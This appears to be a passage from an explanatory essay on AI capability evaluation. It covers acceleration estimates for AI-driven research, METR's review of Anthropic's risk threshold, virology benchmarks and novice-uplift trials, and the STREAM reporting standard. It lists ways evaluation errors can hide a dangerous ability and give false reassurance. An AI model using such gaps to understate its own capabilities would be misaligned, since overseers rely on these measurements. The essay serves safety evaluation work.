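The ratio of the two slopes depends on whether a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Moving the index's zero leaves both slopes unchanged, and changing the size of a point multiplies both by the same factor, so neither affects the ratio.

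The index assumes that a given rise in capability always multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor. Suppose a year's progress at the old pace multiplies the odds by five, so a year at twice that pace multiplies them by 25. Starting from 50%, a model would reach 83% at the old pace and 96% at the new one, gains of 33 and 46 percentage points. The second gain is twice the first on the index, but only 1.4 times as large on a scale proportional to percentage points.

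Both curves fitted Ho and colleagues' data equally well, so we may not be able to tell from the scores alone which ratio is right. The problem is smaller in a real index, which relies on harder benchmarks as models approach 100% on the old ones. But the result then depends on how far apart the index places the old and new benchmarks. Anthropic's benchmarks are mostly internal, so outsiders can't check this.

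### Competing explanations

The same scores could also reflect a single jump instead of a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. Including unreleased models makes this explanation hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well.

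The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began training them to reason at length. Epoch AI found that the best index score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster in 2024, but their rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company therefore had one acceleration, and Anthropic's may be the same as OpenAI's, but later.

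On this view, AI doing research may not have caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR thinks it caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment very uncertain and agrees that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

The lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers is inconclusive. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are a poor standard for judging Anthropic's.

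Progress may also have sped up in only some abilities. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI similarly warned that the 2024 acceleration may not have extended to tasks that are harder to check.

### Applying Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speedup in its research, so small differences in the estimate seemed important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible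 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that METR got by changing its analysis. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. The decision therefore didn't depend on a difference of 0.03, but the public can't verify it from past scores.

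The choice of models also affects estimates of how much AI helps researchers. Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Part of the progress comes from more computing power for training, so researchers have to find better methods 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding those methods takes labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so doubling it takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times.

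Cotra therefore estimates an initial speed-up of four to nine times for researchers, and perhaps ten times now, because the easiest improvements have already been found. But if progress is only 1.4 times as fast, then under the same assumptions methods need to arrive 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the initial speed-up is about three times.

### Beating experts and helping novices

In biology, a system can match or outscore experts without reaching a threshold defined in terms of novices. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 322 questions, some with images, about problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

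This result is alarming if people fail to make a virus because they can't answer such questions. But many virologists score about 22% on the test and still do successful laboratory work, so a score twice as high doesn't show that a model could guide somebody through the whole process. A novice also has to describe the problem to the model, understand its answer and carry out the steps by hand.

Researchers can test this directly with a trial that gives some novices access to AI and others only the internet. In mid-2025, the research organization Active Site ran one with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using tasks that together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those without it.

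The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. When so few people in either group finish, researchers can't detect a moderate benefit from the completion rate, so the individual tasks are more informative.

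A later study gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. AI models working alone often did better than the novices with AI, which suggests the novices weren't getting as much help from the models as they could have.

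The difference between the two studies suggests that AI helped much more with answering questions than with laboratory work. The laboratory trial is the closer match for a threshold about novices creating a biological threat. However, it used models from mid-2025, so it is limited evidence about current systems, which may explain procedures better or spot mistakes in a photograph.

### False reassurance and false alarm

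An error in a difficulty anchor gives false reassurance if it hides a dangerous ability, and causes a false alarm if it makes a system look more capable than it is. The table lists some common errors and which of these effects each usually has.

| Error | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Timing only the people who succeed | False reassurance, because long tasks look shorter |
| Choosing items because current models fail them | False reassurance, because AI looks weaker than people |
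| Assuming that a system worse than experts can't help novices | False reassurance |
| Random errors in the longest task times | False alarm at 50% success |
| Baseliners with little motivation or the wrong skills | False alarm, because people look weaker than they are |
| Treating written answers as proof of laboratory ability | False alarm |

Whether a test overstates the risk from AI can depend on the threat. Tasks that a program can grade tend to overstate how much office work AI could take over. In hacking, a program can check whether an attack worked, so this kind of test reflects the real danger more closely.

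An error also matters less if it affects the threshold and the measurement equally. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at the hardest task a reference model can do, then measures both that model and a new one with the same inaccurate human times. If all the times are half what they should be, both measured horizons are halved and the comparison stays the same. The same error would distort a comparison with a fixed threshold of 40 human hours, because the developer chose that number separately from the measurements.

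Reassuring claims need especially good evidence, since a mistake could leave a dangerous system without safeguards. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly for this reason. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its model, but METR concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

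False alarms also disrupt work, but a developer can sometimes limit the disruption. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber. In the following week, computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analyzed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. These figures don't include delays to Astra itself, which may have been the greater disruption.

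### What STREAM requires

Readers can judge these errors only if developers report how they made the comparison. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) draw on advice from 23 experts in government, industry, academia and civil society to propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They cite reports that claim an AI model is "above human average" without saying how expert those humans were.

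If a developer uses a human baseline, STREAM requires its report to include:

- who the people were and how the developer recruited them
- statistics on their performance, and any differences between their test and the AI system's
- how the developer elicited their performance, which would cover matters such as instructions, time and incentives.

Differences between the tests given to people and to models are easy to miss. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI changed a benchmark of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. If people had taken only the multiple-choice version, they could have guessed some answers correctly, and their score would be too high for a fair comparison with a model that took the open-ended version.

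A developer without a human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and give another point of comparison, such as an earlier model's score or a prediction by experts. The requirement is useful in biology, where some tasks are too dangerous to give to volunteers.

Under STREAM, a report should also state which results would show that a system has a dangerous ability, which would rule it out, and whether the developer registered these conditions in advance. In the 40-hour example, a developer could still choose between contractors and its own staff as the standard after seeing the result. But its report would have to disclose whether it had registered the conditions before the test, so readers could give less weight to a standard chosen afterwards.

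Some details, such as sample questions about a dangerous procedure, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body.

The standard covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could compare its model with five poorly motivated students and still satisfy the baseline requirements by describing them accurately. STREAM's main criteria are also limited to benchmarks. For trials with novices, McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance in an appendix.
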